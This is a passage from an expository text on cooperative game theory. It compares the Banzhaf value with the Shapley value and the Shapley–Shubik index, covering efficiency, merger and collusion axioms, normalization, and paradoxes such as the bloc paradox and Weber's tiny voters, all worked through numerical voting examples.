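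Weber did not think that rescaling the values to add up to 1 solved the problem. Rescaling means dividing by a sum that combines different people's beliefs, which he called "a probabilistic analogue of adding apples and oranges". The normalized index also has other problems.

Weber's argument is valid, but it depends on the premise about invitations, which users of the Banzhaf measure need not accept. When A, B and C vote by tossing coins, nobody invites anybody. In that one process, A is decisive with probability 3/4, and B and C with probability 1/4 each. These probabilities can add up to more than 1 because more than one voter can be decisive in the same vote. Weber showed that the Banzhaf values cannot all be probabilities of being the single pivotal voter. He meant this as an objection to measuring voting power with them, but they don't need to be such probabilities to measure voting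 power. The objection has more force in a surplus game, where a division must credit each unit of money once. Even there, his argument is hardly needed, since whatever three partners believe, they cannot take 150 out of 100.

### When an outsider pays

A defender of the Banzhaf value can reply that the total matters only if the players divide a fixed sum. In the introduction to *Probabilistic values for games* (1988), Weber saw no reason why players' separate assessments of their own positions should be "jointly efficient". Three people can each judge a seat in a venture to be worth 50 to them without being owed a total of 150.

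An employer can go a step further and pay bonuses based on the Banzhaf value. Suppose a firm has a project worth 100 to it and promises each of three engineers a tenth of their Banzhaf value. If any two of them can finish the project, each gets 5 and the firm pays 15. If the project needs all three, each gets 2.50 and the firm pays 7.50. The bonuses don't have to add up to a fixed total, because the firm sets the rate in advance and pays from its own funds. But the firm has to accept that its total payment depends on how many engineers the project needs. The engineers also get half as much when each of them is indispensable, which is odd if the firm always puts all three on the project. This happens because the Banzhaf value averages over incomplete teams that the firm never uses.

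Machover also mentions a theorem, from his book with Felsenthal, by which the Banzhaf measure is the expected payoff to an outsider who buys the voter's vote, not to the voter. For example, a lobbyist gains 100 if a motion passes in a committee of three that decides by simple majority. If the lobbyist turns one member's certain no into a certain yes and the other two vote at random, the chance of passing rises from 1/4 to 3/4. The lobbyist's expected gain is 50, which is the member's Banzhaf value in money. If the member would otherwise have tossed a coin, the chance rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and the expected gain is 25.

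This gives the Banzhaf value a clear meaning as a price, and nothing requires the prices to add up to 100. But each price holds only while the other members vote by coin toss. The first vote the lobbyist buys is worth 25. The second is worth another 25 and makes the motion certain to pass, so the third is worth nothing. All three votes together are worth 50 to the lobbyist, but buying them at their separate prices would cost 75. So an outsider can use the Banzhaf value to price one vote, but would overpay by using it to price the whole committee.

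Whether efficiency matters depends on what people use the values for. *Necessary players and values* gives microarray games, in which the players are genes, as a case where a value need not be efficient. A ranking of genes is just as useful if the scores add up to 0.8. Efficiency does matter when people share a cost. If three households share a bill of 100 for a service they can get only if all three join, each would pay 25 by the Banzhaf value, leaving the builder 25 short. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018), a review of methods for ranking the nodes of a network, therefore calls the Banzhaf index unsuitable for dividing payoffs.

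### The Shapley–Shubik index without the efficiency axiom

The Shapley–Shubik index is assumed to sum to 1 across voters, which seems to be a defect if efficiency is out of place in a measure of influence. Several theorists have responded by deriving the index from assumptions that include no condition on the total.

Einy and Haimanko (2011), in *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, describe earlier attempts to characterize the index without that axiom. In 1977 Alvin Roth treated a power index as a player's preferences between roles. He assumed that a player is indifferent between being one of t indispensable members and having a 1/t chance of being a dictator and otherwise no power. By the Banzhaf measure, one of three indispensable members would accept a 1/4 chance instead of 1/3. Laruelle and Valenciano (2001) required that when a minimal winning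 coalition stops winning, its members' total loss of power equals the outsiders' total gain.

If A and B can no longer pass a motion together in [3; 2, 1, 1], A and C decide everything. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, A and B each lose 1/6 and C gains 1/3. Under the Banzhaf measure, A and B each lose 1/4, but C gains only 1/4. Einy and Haimanko remark that requiring total losses to equal total gains is effectively the same as requiring efficiency, because it keeps total power constant across all voting rules.

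Their own substitute, the gain-loss axiom, is weaker. It requires that if some player has more power under one rule than under another, then some other player has less, but the loser can be any other player and the loss can be any size. Combined with the transfer property, symmetry and zero power for null players, the axiom yields the Shapley–Shubik index up to a constant factor. Requiring that a dictator have a power of 1 fixes the factor.

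The proof uses committees of n members with one vote each. If a proposal needs s + 1 votes, a member is decisive only when exactly s of the others vote yes. That happens for C(n−1, s) coalitions, so each member's power is C(n−1, s) × p(s), where p(s) is the weight on each coalition of size s. Members have equal power by symmetry, so if changing the number of votes needed raised one member's power, it would raise everyone's, which would violate the gain-loss axiom. So C(n−1, s) × p(s) has to be the same for every s, and only weights proportional to Shapley's have this property.

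The committee of seven suggests that influence does not obey the axiom that one player's gain must come with another's loss, because every member's Banzhaf measure rises when simple majority replaces unanimity. Einy and Haimanko justify the axiom by describing a "strife for power" in which winners imply losers. That description fits a contest for a prize, but a supporter of the Banzhaf measure disputes that influence works the same way. For surplus games, Einy and Haimanko have to restrict the axiom to pairs of games in which the coalition of all players has the same worth. Without this restriction, even the Shapley value would violate the axiom, since all players can gain when there is more money to divide.

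Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, later tried to derive the total of 1 from an assumption that one might reasonably expect a measure of influence to satisfy. For a voting rule without veto players, he lets each player in turn drop out while the rule for winning stays the same, and averages a given player's power over all these cases. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, this average always equals the player's power in the original game. Haimanko proved that no other index with the transfer property and the usual values for dictators and null players satisfies this equality, even if we require it for only one suitable game for each player in each possible group of active players.

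In a committee of three that decides by simple majority, each member has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. If one member drops out, the remaining two must agree, so each of them has an index of 1/2 and the member who left has 0. A member's average over the three possible departures is (1/2 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 1/3, as Haimanko's condition requires. The Banzhaf measure has the same average, but it is 1/2 in the full committee, so it fails the condition.

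The Banzhaf measure fails Haimanko's condition only because of the case in which the member is absent. When either colleague drops out, the member's measure stays at 1/2, so a member who is sure to attend is as likely to be decisive with one colleague as with two. The condition requires a member's power when everybody attends to equal an average that includes the member's own absence, and it is hard to see why a measure of influence over votes should satisfy that.

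## What the Banzhaf value preserves when players merge

The players' Shapley values always add up to the worth of the coalition of all players. Their Banzhaf values need not, but when two players merge and act as one, the merged player's Banzhaf value is exactly the sum of their two old values. The game theorist Ehud Lehrer introduced this property, called 2-efficiency, in 1988.

Suppose players i and j merge into one player p. In the merged game, which *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom* (Nowak, 1997) defines, a coalition without p keeps its original worth, and a coalition with p is worth what it was with both i and j in place of p. A value is 2-efficient if the amounts it assigns to i and j in the original game always add up to the amount it assigns to p in the merged game.

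To prove that the Banzhaf value has this property, take any coalition S of the other players. Player i can join S, or S with j already in it, and player j can join S, or S with i already in it. These four marginal contributions add up to

[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] + [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})] + [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] + [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i})] = 2[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S)].

Suppose players i and j merge into one player p, and let β denote the Banzhaf value. For each coalition S of the other players, add i's marginal contributions to S and to S with j, and j's marginal contributions to S and to S with i. The worths of S with only one of the two players cancel, leaving twice p's marginal contribution to S. Each contribution has a weight of 1/2^(n−1) in the original game with n players, so twice that contribution has a weight of 1/2^(n−2). This is the weight in the merged game, which has one player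 fewer. Adding over every S therefore gives β(i) + β(j) = β(p).

The cancellation works only because the Banzhaf value gives the same weight to i joining S as to i joining S ∪ {j}. The Shapley value weights them differently (1/3 and 1/6 when S is empty and there are three players), so a merger can change the pair's total. In [3; 2, 1, 1], if B and C merge, the game becomes [3; 2, 2], where neither player can pass anything alone. If A and B merge, they have three votes and become a dictator.

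| Merger | Banzhaf, apart | Banzhaf, merged | Shapley, apart | Shapley, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 | 1 | 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 | 1 |

Under the Shapley value both pairs gain 1/6 by merging. In other games a pair loses by merging. If three partners are all indispensable, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and if two of them merge, their total falls from 2/3 to 1/2. This loss explains the gain in [3; 2, 1, 1], which is a sum of two-player unanimity games minus the three-player one. Merging doesn't change a pair's total in the two-player games, so subtracting the three-player game turns its loss of 1/6 into a gain of 1/6.

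### Three players at once

If three partners can earn 100 only by all taking part, each has a Banzhaf value of 25, for a total of 75. If all three merge, the merged player can earn 100 alone and has a value of 100. Their combined value therefore rises by 25, even though merging two players never changes the combined value of those two.

If the partners merge in two steps, the extra 25 goes to the one who stays out of the first merger. When the first two merge, they keep their combined 50, but the third partner's value rises from 25 to 50, because that partner now depends on one other decision instead of two. When the merged pair then joins the third partner, their combined value stays at 100. An outsider can also lose from a merger. If any two of the partners can earn the 100, two who merge keep their combined 100, while the third falls from 50 to 0.

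Extending 2-efficiency to groups of every size would imply efficiency. Merging all the players leaves one player, whose value is v(N), so the original players' values would have to add up to v(N).

### Agreements between players who stay separate

Two players can also act together while both remain in the game. Haller (1994) studied two such agreements. In a proxy agreement, one player gives the other all its votes or resources and becomes a null player. In an association, either player can commit the resources of both, so a coalition with one of them counts as having both. In 2002 Marcin Malawski added a third arrangement, distrust, in which neither player contributes anything unless both are present. *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks* (Cho and Ju, 2016) calls associations inclusive collusion and distrust exclusive collusion, and defines both for groups of any size.

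B and C could promise each other not to deal with A separately, which is a case of distrust. Their options in [3; 2, 1, 1] are:

| Agreement between B and C | Winning coalitions | Shapley, B + C | Banzhaf, B + C | Banzhaf, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | AB, AC, ABC | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| association | AB, AC, ABC | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| proxy held by B | AB, ABC | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| distrust | ABC | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

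The association changes nothing here because A already needs only one of B and C. If all three votes were necessary, the same association would produce the game [3; 2, 1, 1]. A could then choose between B and C, so their joint Shapley value would fall from 2/3 to 1/3.

Haller found that the sum of two players' Banzhaf values stays the same in every game when they form a proxy agreement or an association. Under the Shapley value, however, an association weakens the pair in committees with one vote per member if the quota is high enough. A proxy agreement weakens the pair in some weighted majority games, but in a committee of n members with one vote each, it raises their total from 2/n to 2/(n − 1) if passing a proposal takes at least two votes but not all n. Casajus later showed that neutrality to proxies, to associations and to distrust are equivalent, so a value that satisfies one satisfies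 all three.

### Why no value can have both properties

When three partners are all indispensable, symmetry and efficiency give each of them 1/3. If two of them merge, two indispensable players remain, and by the same axioms each gets 1/2. But 2-efficiency requires the merged player to get the sum of the two partners' shares, which is 2/3. So no symmetric value is both efficient and 2-efficient.

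Dropping symmetry does not remove the conflict. Van den Brink (2009) proved in *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games* that no value can be efficient and neutral to collusion while giving null players zero. Cho and Ju's proof of a more general theorem, applied to three players, uses the game [3; 2, 1, 1]. If B and C form an association, a venture that needs A and B becomes this game, as does one that needs A and C and one that needs all three. A value that is neutral to associations must therefore give B and C the same total in all three ventures.

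In the venture that needs A and B, C is a null player, so B alone receives this total. In the venture that needs A and C, C alone receives it. A's share is therefore the same with either partner. By the same argument, B and C also have fixed shares in any two-player venture. These shares must add up to 1 for every pair, so each is 1/2. B and C then get 1/2 together in the venture that needs all three, and so does every other pair. Adding up the three pairs counts each player twice, so the players receive 3/4 in total, while efficiency requires 1. (The Banzhaf values in this venture also add up to 3/4.)

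The theorem fails without the condition that null players receive zero. Equal division, which gives every player v(N)/n, is efficient, and agreements among players who keep their seats do not affect it because they do not change v(N). Van den Brink showed that it is the only symmetric value with both properties. If we require linearity instead of symmetry, the value must divide v(N) in fixed proportions, whatever the players contribute.

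Limiting who can collude also removes the conflict, as van den Brink (2012) showed in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*. Cho and Ju let only players who are connected in a network form associations, and found that all three properties are compatible exactly when the network has no cycles. The hierarchical solutions and their weighted combinations then have all three, as do other values, none of them linear. To compute a hierarchical solution, we choose one player as the root of the network. Each player gets the worth of the branch starting at that player, minus the worths of the smaller branches beyond that player.

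Suppose the two workers in the workshop are linked only through the owner, and one worker is the root. The other worker earns nothing alone and gets 0. The owner gets 50 − 0 = 50, and the root worker gets 100 − 50 = 50. This division is efficient and neutral to every permitted association, but it gives one worker 50 and the other 0 for identical work.

### Axioms that single out the Banzhaf value

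Lehrer also used 2-efficiency to characterize the Banzhaf value. *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus and Takeng, 2024) reports a version that requires only one other property, which is that each player in a two-player game gets what they can earn alone plus half of what the two gain by cooperating. Almost every value in the literature, including the Shapley value, has this property.

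To see why these two requirements are enough, let a, b and c be the unknown values in [3; 2, 1, 1]. Merging A and B leaves a dictator and a null player, so a + b = 1. Merging A and C likewise gives a + c = 1. Merging B and C leaves two players who are both needed to win, so b + c = 1/2. Therefore a = 3/4 and b = c = 1/4. In a larger game, three equations of this kind determine any three players' values once we know the values in all games with one player fewer. So the two requirements fix the values for three players, then for four, and so on.

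In 2012 Casajus replaced the condition on two-player games with the dummy player property. A dummy player adds to every coalition exactly what the player earns alone, and should get that amount. This property is hard to dispute, so 2-efficiency is the main substantive assumption. In *Collusion, quarrel, and the Banzhaf value* (2014), Casajus proved a similar theorem in which nobody leaves the game. With more than two players, the dummy player property and neutrality to any one of the three agreements are enough to single out the Banzhaf value. Neither theorem assumes symmetry, because it follows from the other requirements.

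Lehrer originally required only that two players never lose by merging, which is weaker than 2-efficiency, and he combined this condition with linearity. For a linear value on all surplus games, the weaker condition implies 2-efficiency. Multiplying every worth by −1 reverses the sign of every value, so if merging brought a gain in one game, it would bring a loss in the reversed game, which the condition rules out.

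Nowak's axioms, which include neither linearity nor additivity, are 2-efficiency, the dummy player property, equal values for players with equal contributions, and the condition that a player's value depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. He also showed that 2-efficiency cannot be weakened here to Lehrer's condition that merging never hurts. Giving each player their smallest marginal contribution to any coalition satisfies Lehrer's condition and the other three axioms, but in [3; 2, 1, 1] everybody gets 0, while A and B together get 1 if they merge.

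Casajus and Takeng applied the same idea to how players affect each other's values. If B leaves [3; 2, 1, 1], A's Banzhaf value falls from 3/4 to 1/2 because A then needs C, so B's presence adds 1/4 to A's value. C's presence also adds 1/4. If B and C merge, A has 1/2 with the merged player and 0 without, so the merged player adds 1/2, the sum of the two separate effects. Under the Shapley value, B and C add 1/6 each, but the merged player again adds 1/2. Casajus and Takeng proved that the Banzhaf value is the only value that gives the usual amounts in games with one or two players and for which these effects always add up.

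For voting rules, Haimanko (2018), in *The axiom of equivalence to individual power and the Banzhaf index*, required only that the total power of any pair be equivalent to the power of a single player in some game, not necessarily the one formed by merging the pair. He proved that this condition, together with the usual semivalue axioms for voting rules, yields the Banzhaf measure.

Other characterizations do not use mergers. Dubey and Shapley's *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979) keeps the null player, symmetry and transfer axioms but replaces efficiency with the requirement that the players' power add up to the number of swings in the game, divided by 2^(n−1) for the measure rather than the raw counts. The proof uses the unanimity games, as Shapley's does. But anybody who accepts that total has already agreed that swings are the right thing to count, so the theorem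 will not persuade a supporter of the Shapley–Shubik index.

A 2019 theorem, which *Necessary players and values* restates, shows that the Banzhaf value is the only value that is additive, gives null players zero, and gives an indispensable player the average worth of the coalitions containing that player. The last property determines the indispensable players' values in unanimity games, and additivity extends the result to all games. If we instead average the coalitions of each size first and then average over the sizes, we get the Shapley value.

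Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014), in *Decomposition of the space of TU-games, Strong Transfer Invariance and the Banzhaf value*, characterized the Banzhaf value with two conditions: the dummy player property, and the requirement that moving worth from one coalition to another doesn't change the value of a player who belongs to both. In [3; 2, 1, 1], the coalitions A, AB, AC and ABC are worth 0, 1, 1 and 1. If we move 1/4 from each of the last three to A, all four are worth 3/4. A now adds 3/4 to every coalition, so A is a dummy player with a value of 3/4. The second condition is reasonable if all coalitions are equally likely. It is odd for dividing money, because the three players would share ABC's worth, which has fallen from 1 to 3/4, yet A's value stays the same.

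### The product rule for voting in two stages

For his square-root rule, Penrose multiplied a citizen's chance of being decisive at home by the delegate's chance of being decisive in the council. *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* (Dubey, Einy and Haimanko, 2005) makes this multiplication an axiom. It proves that the Banzhaf measure is the only power index that satisfies this axiom, the transfer property, and the condition that nobody has negative power and somebody has positive power.

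Suppose A, B and C are delegates in a council with the rule [3; 2, 1, 1], and each represents a district of three citizens who decide by simple majority. Each citizen is decisive within the district with probability 1/2. A citizen in A's district therefore has measure 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and a citizen in either of the other districts has measure 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

The two events depend on different people's votes, so their probabilities always multiply. But the delegate's chance of being decisive equals the delegate's Banzhaf measure only if the other delegates vote yes with probability 1/2. The product rule therefore holds for a citizen under every council rule exactly when half of the possible sets of yes-voters in each other district carry that district. The citizen's own district can use any rule. If the districts of B and C required unanimity, their delegates would each vote yes with probability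 1/8, and A's delegate would be decisive with probability 1 − (7/8)² = 15/64. A citizen in A's district would then have a measure of 15/128, or about 0.12, instead of 0.375.

Randolph, Greenwald and Goktas (2024), in *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games*, point out that the usual calculation assumes balance: a group wins exactly when the people outside it would lose. Supermajority rules violate this assumption. Under the 60-vote rule in the US Senate, for example, neither 50 senators nor the other 50 can pass a motion. Balance is slightly stronger than the product rule needs, which is only that half of all sets win. If four citizens pass a motion whenever citizens 1 and 2, 1 and 4, or 3 and 4 agree, 8 of the 16 sets win. This rule is not balanced, because 1 and 2 can pass a motion without 3 and 4, and 3 and 4 can pass one without 1 and 2.

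The product rule also makes calculations feasible for very large electorates. Randolph and colleagues applied it to Slovenia's National Council, where roughly 2 million voters indirectly choose 40 members. They found that a voter in the town of Velenje has about three times the power of a voter in Ljubljana, the capital.

The Shapley–Shubik index does not have this property. Suppose A votes in person, while B and C are delegates of three-citizen districts that decide by simple majority. A's Banzhaf measure is still 3/4, but A's Shapley–Shubik index falls from 2/3 to 22/35, or 0.63. When all citizens say yes with the same probability p, the delegates say yes with probability 3p² − 2p³ instead of p, which changes the average slope. A's influence over the council therefore appears to depend on how B's and C's districts decide, even though the council's rule is the same.

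### Merging as a reason to pay by the Banzhaf value

If a payment rule gives people more or less in total when they merge, they have a reason to merge or split up just for the payment. Under the Shapley value, if two partners are indispensable to a project worth 100, each gets 50. If one of them registers an assistant as a third indispensable partner, that partner and the assistant together get 66⅔. Under the Banzhaf value, the partner gets 50 without the assistant, and the partner and assistant together also get 50, so the partner has no reason to register one.

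This helps a firm that pays its engineers a tenth of their Banzhaf values out of its own funds. The firm doesn't have to check whether two names on the payroll are one person, or whether two engineers have agreed to act as one, because the pair's total bonus is the same either way. But this holds only for mergers of two. If all three engineers are indispensable, they get a total of 7.50 as individuals and 10 if they register as one, so they have a reason to merge.

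This property also does not protect the other players. When one partner registers an assistant, the other partner's Banzhaf value falls from 50 to 25, although the project and the other partner's work have not changed. A partner with a grudge could do this without losing anything.

This advantage disappears when the players have to share a fixed sum. The Banzhaf value can keep a pair's total the same after a merger only because the total for all players can change. In [3; 2, 1, 1], the total for all players is 5/4 before B and C merge and 1 afterwards. If we rescale the values to add up to 1, B and C together have 2/5 before merging and 1/2 after, so merging again benefits them.

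It is also not clear that a division of money should ignore such agreements. If B and C promise each other not to deal with A separately, they can expect a larger part of the fund. Under the Shapley value, their total doubles from 1/3 to 2/3. Under the Banzhaf value, A's share falls from 3/4 to 1/4 but B and C gain nothing, so a quarter of the fund is left unassigned.

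## The normalized Banzhaf index as a sharing rule

The obvious way to make Banzhaf values add up is to divide each one by their total and multiply by the amount available. Player i then gets

β(i) × v(N) / Σ β(j),

where v(N) is the worth of the coalition of all players and the sum runs over everyone. For a voting rule v(N) is 1, and these shares are the normalized Banzhaf index. The total for [3; 2, 1, 1] is 5/4, so A's 3/4 becomes 3/5, and B's and C's 1/4 become 1/5 each. If the three are dividing a fund of 100, they get 60, 20 and 20.

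Banzhaf did not propose this. Felsenthal and Machover attribute the step to his followers, do not know who took it first, and admit that in 1995 they too misread the index as a share of some fixed quantity. In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, Dubey and Shapley warned that the normalization is "not as innocent as it seems" and recommended the unscaled measure instead, but few users took notice. *Individual weighted excess and least square values*, a later paper on ways to make values add up to the total, credits the method to Dubey and Shapley.

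Shapley proved that only his value is efficient, symmetric and additive and gives null players zero. Any other rule that makes the Banzhaf values add up to the surplus must therefore violate symmetry, additivity or the null player condition. Dividing each Banzhaf value by their total violates additivity.

### A fund of 100

The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on. In the fund governed by [3; 2, 1, 1], it contains only the division that gives A all 100.

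| Rule | A | B | C | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shapley value | 66⅔ | 16⅔ | 16⅔ | 83⅓ |
| Normalized Banzhaf | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Neither value is stable in the sense of the core. A and B could gain 20 by leaving under the normalized Banzhaf rule, and 16⅔ under the Shapley value. This isn't a strong reason to prefer either, because the core is often empty. For example, if any two of three partners can claim a fund of 100, a division in the core must give each pair at least 100. Adding up the three pairs counts every partner twice, so the partners would need 150 in total. That is more than the fund holds, so the core is empty.

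The normalized rule gives the two weaker players more than the Shapley value does here, but in other games it gives weaker players much less. By Leech's figures, Sun Life's largest shareholder would receive 98 of a prize of 100 under the normalized rule, compared with 28 under the Shapley value.

### What the axioms justify

Van der Laan and van den Brink (1998), in *Axiomatizations of the normalized Banzhaf value and the Shapley value*, acknowledged that the normalized rule fails some of the axioms behind the Banzhaf value, and they gave parallel sets of axioms for the normalized rule and the Shapley value. The parallel is clearest in a theorem about fractions instead of amounts of money, from van den Brink and van der Laan (1999), *Core Concepts for Share Vectors*. A *share function* gives the players in each game fractions that add up to 1, so efficiency is part of the definition. Two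 of the theorem's axioms are familiar: a null player's share is zero, and interchangeable players have equal shares.

The third axiom requires the shares in a game formed by combining two games to be a weighted average of the shares in the separate games. Ordinary additivity would not work for shares, because two lists that each add up to 1 would together add up to 2. If each game is weighted by the amount of money in it, the Shapley shares are the only ones that satisfy all three axioms, while the normalized Banzhaf shares are the only ones if the weight is the sum of the players' Banzhaf values.

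The running example shows how the weights produce the difference. In a unanimity game with t indispensable players, the first two axioms already give each of them 1/t, so the two rules agree. The game [3; 2, 1, 1] plus the unanimity game of ABC equals the unanimity game of AB plus that of AC. The Banzhaf totals of these four games are 5/4, 3/4, 1 and 1. If A's share in [3; 2, 1, 1] is x, the third axiom requires

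(5/4)x + (3/4)(1/3) = 1/2 + 1/2,

so x = 3/5. If all four games have the same weight, as they do when we weight them by money, the equation is x + 1/3 = 1 and x = 2/3.

The best case for the normalized rule is that it divides the whole surplus, pays nothing to people who contribute nothing, pays equal contributors equally, and keeps the ratios between Banzhaf values. A partnership that already measures a partner's worth by their average marginal contribution over all coalitions may want this division, with A paid three times as much as B.

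However, the theorem gives no reason to accept that measure. Van den Brink and van der Laan prove the same result for every set of positive weights on coalition sizes, with a matching version of the third axiom for each set. They say the right weights for combining games depend on the application. For dividing money, the natural weight is the amount of money in each game, which leads to the Shapley value.

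They also adapt the core to the normalized rule. In the ordinary core, a coalition's share must be at least the amount it can earn alone divided by the amount everyone earns together. Their *Banzhaf share-core* uses Banzhaf totals in that fraction instead. The total for A and B on their own is 1, and the total for all three is 5/4, so A and B together must get at least 4/5. The same goes for A and C, so neither B nor C can get more than 1/5. The division 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 therefore gives B and C the most that the share-core allows. But A and B can still get the whole fund without C, so they have a reason to leave if they are given only four fifths of it.

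### Two projects in one account

Suppose A, B and C share the fund of 100 under [3; 2, 1, 1], and a second project, also worth 100, needs A and B but not C. If they divide each project separately by the normalized rule, they get 60, 20 and 20 from the first and 50, 50 and 0 from the second. If they treat the two projects as one game worth 200, their Banzhaf values are 125, 75 and 25. These add up to 225, so normalizing them to 200 reduces each by a ninth.

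| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First project | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Second project | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Shared separately | 110 | 70 | 20 |
| Shared as one game | 111.1 | 66.7 | 22.2 |
| Shapley value, either way | 116.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 |

In the joint account, the first project has a weight of five ninths and the second four ninths, although both bring in the same money. Merging the accounts therefore costs B, who does better from the second project, 3.3. C gains 2.2, despite contributing nothing to the second project. The partners would have to agree on whether to merge the accounts before they could divide the money, and each would know which choice paid them best.

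The rule can shift larger sums between members when one of them has an independent income. Let A, B and C each be indispensable to a project worth 100, and let a fourth person, D, earn 100 alone in an unrelated business. D adds 100 to every coalition and so has a Banzhaf value of 100, while the other three have 25 each. Sharing the 200 in proportion to these values gives D 114.3 and the others 28.6 each, instead of the 33⅓ they would have without D. If any two of A, B and C can complete the project, their values are 50 each, the total is 250, and D receives 80, so D would do better to leave and earn 100 alone.

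The Banzhaf value always gives D 100 by the dummy player property, but normalization does not preserve that property. The rule scales D's income up or down according to the gap between the total of three other people's Banzhaf values and the worth of their own project. A firm could avoid this by separating out individual earnings first and normalizing only what remains, but the problem persists when nobody can earn anything alone, as in the joint account of A, B and C.

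### More power and a smaller share

The index can also mislead when used to compare voting rules. In [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], three voters must agree and the fourth has no vote. Each of the three has a Banzhaf measure of 1/4 and an index of 1/3. If the fourth person gets a vote and the quota stays the same, the rule becomes [3; 1, 1, 1, 1]. The first voter is then decisive when exactly two of the other three vote yes, which happens in three cases out of eight. The first voter's measure rises from 1/4 to 3/8, but their index falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

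Felsenthal and Machover write that people commonly conclude from such figures that the voter has lost power. This is wrong because the total of the measures has doubled, from 3/4 to 3/2. The smaller share is reasonable as a division of a fund, because four equal claimants have replaced three.

The index is harder to defend when a voter's share falls after acquiring someone else's vote. This happens in [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] when the voter with six votes annexes the vote of one of the small voters, changing the rule to [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1].

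| | Measure before | Measure after | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annexing voter | 33/64 | 34/64 | 47.8% | 47.2% |
| Voter with five votes | 31/64 | 30/64 | 44.9% | 41.7% |
| Each remaining small voter | 1/64 | 2/64 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Total | 69/64 | 72/64 | 100% | 100% |

The annexing voter's measure rises to 34/64, or 17/32, which is the sum of the two old measures, as 2-efficiency requires. But its index falls from 11/23 to 17/36. A small voter is decisive only when the largest voter says yes, the voter with five votes says no, and all the other small voters say yes. After the annexation, one fewer small voter has to agree, so this is twice as likely. The four remaining small voters now have a combined measure of 8/64, compared with 5/64 for all five before. This raises the total enough that the annexing voter's share of it shrinks.

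Felsenthal and Machover called this the bloc paradox. They first rejected the index because of the paradox and later accepted the paradox as a harmless fact about relative influence, but it is not harmless if the index is used to divide money. With a fund of 100, the largest voter would get 47.8 before the annexation and 47.2 after it, and so should refuse the extra vote even if it were free. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, the same voter would get 52.4 before and 53.3 after.

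### Weber's tiny voters

The annexation moves the index by less than one point. Weber found a case in which a negligible change in votes moves almost all of the index. Three large voters hold 40 + e, 30 and 20 votes, where e is a small number that can be positive, zero or negative. Many tiny voters share the remaining 10 − e equally, and a proposal needs 55 votes.

When the tiny voters are numerous and vote by coin toss, nearly half of their votes are yes. The first large voter can pass a proposal with either of the other two, because 40 + 20 already exceeds the quota. The second and third together have only 50 votes and need five more from the tiny voters. Whether they get them depends on whether five is more or less than half of what the tiny voters hold.

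- If e is slightly above 0, the tiny voters hold slightly less than 10 votes, so five is more than half and the second and third voters lose. The large voters are in effect playing [3; 2, 1, 1], and their shares tend to 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.
- If e is slightly below 0, five is less than half and the second and third voters win. Any two large voters can now pass a proposal, and their shares tend to 1/3 each.
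- If e is exactly 0, the second and third voters need exactly half of the tiny votes, and the shares of all three large voters tend to 0.

The last case follows from the square-root formula for a large electorate. With k tiny voters, each is decisive when the first large voter says no, the other two say yes, and the other tiny voters split evenly. The probability of this is about (1/8)√(2/(πk)). The tiny voters' measures therefore sum to about (1/8)√(2k/π), which grows without limit as k rises, while the three large voters' measures settle at 5/8, 3/8 and 3/8. Since the normalized index divides each measure by the sum of all of them, the tiny voters' combined share approaches 1.

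The effect does not need infinitely many voters. With a thousand tiny ones, the shares are as follows.

| Large voters' votes | First | Second | Third | All tiny voters | First, by Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 30, 20 | 59.7% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 0.5% | 39.0% |
| 40, 30, 20 | 13.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 69.6% | 37.5% |
| 39, 30, 20 | 32.3% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 3.2% | 36.5% |

In the middle row, the first voter could more than double its share of a prize by giving one of its 40 votes to the tiny voters, whose joint share would fall from 69.6% to 3.2% even though they had gained a vote. The Shapley–Shubik index, which averages over all levels of support from 0 to 1 instead of using only one half, moves by about one percentage point at each step and in the right direction.

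Weber blamed the inconsistent beliefs he had found in the Banzhaf value. At e = 0 each tiny voter thinks it is more likely to be pivotal than the other tiny voters are, and away from 0 it thinks it is less likely. The large voters' shares therefore depend on whether the small voters are collectively optimistic or pessimistic. Weber concluded that the Shapley–Shubik index is the only value anyone should use to measure power in weighted voting.

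His example does not show that much. The first voter's unscaled measure also changes abruptly when there are very many tiny voters, but it falls from 3/4 to 5/8 to 1/2 as the voter gives up votes, as one would expect. We also don't need beliefs to explain the jump in the shares. When a thousand people nearly tie, many of them are decisive at once. The measure correctly records that each one's vote would have changed the result, but the normalized index treats each record as a claim on the same fund.

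The jump occurs only when some coalition of large voters needs almost exactly half of the scattered votes to win. Few companies or councils will meet this condition, but anyone negotiating over weights or a quota could look for the jump and push for values just to one side of it.

### Adding instead of multiplying

A different repair leaves the gaps between players alone. Find the difference between the surplus and the Banzhaf total, divide it equally among the n players, and add the result to each player's value:

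β(i) + [v(N) − Σ β(j)] / n.

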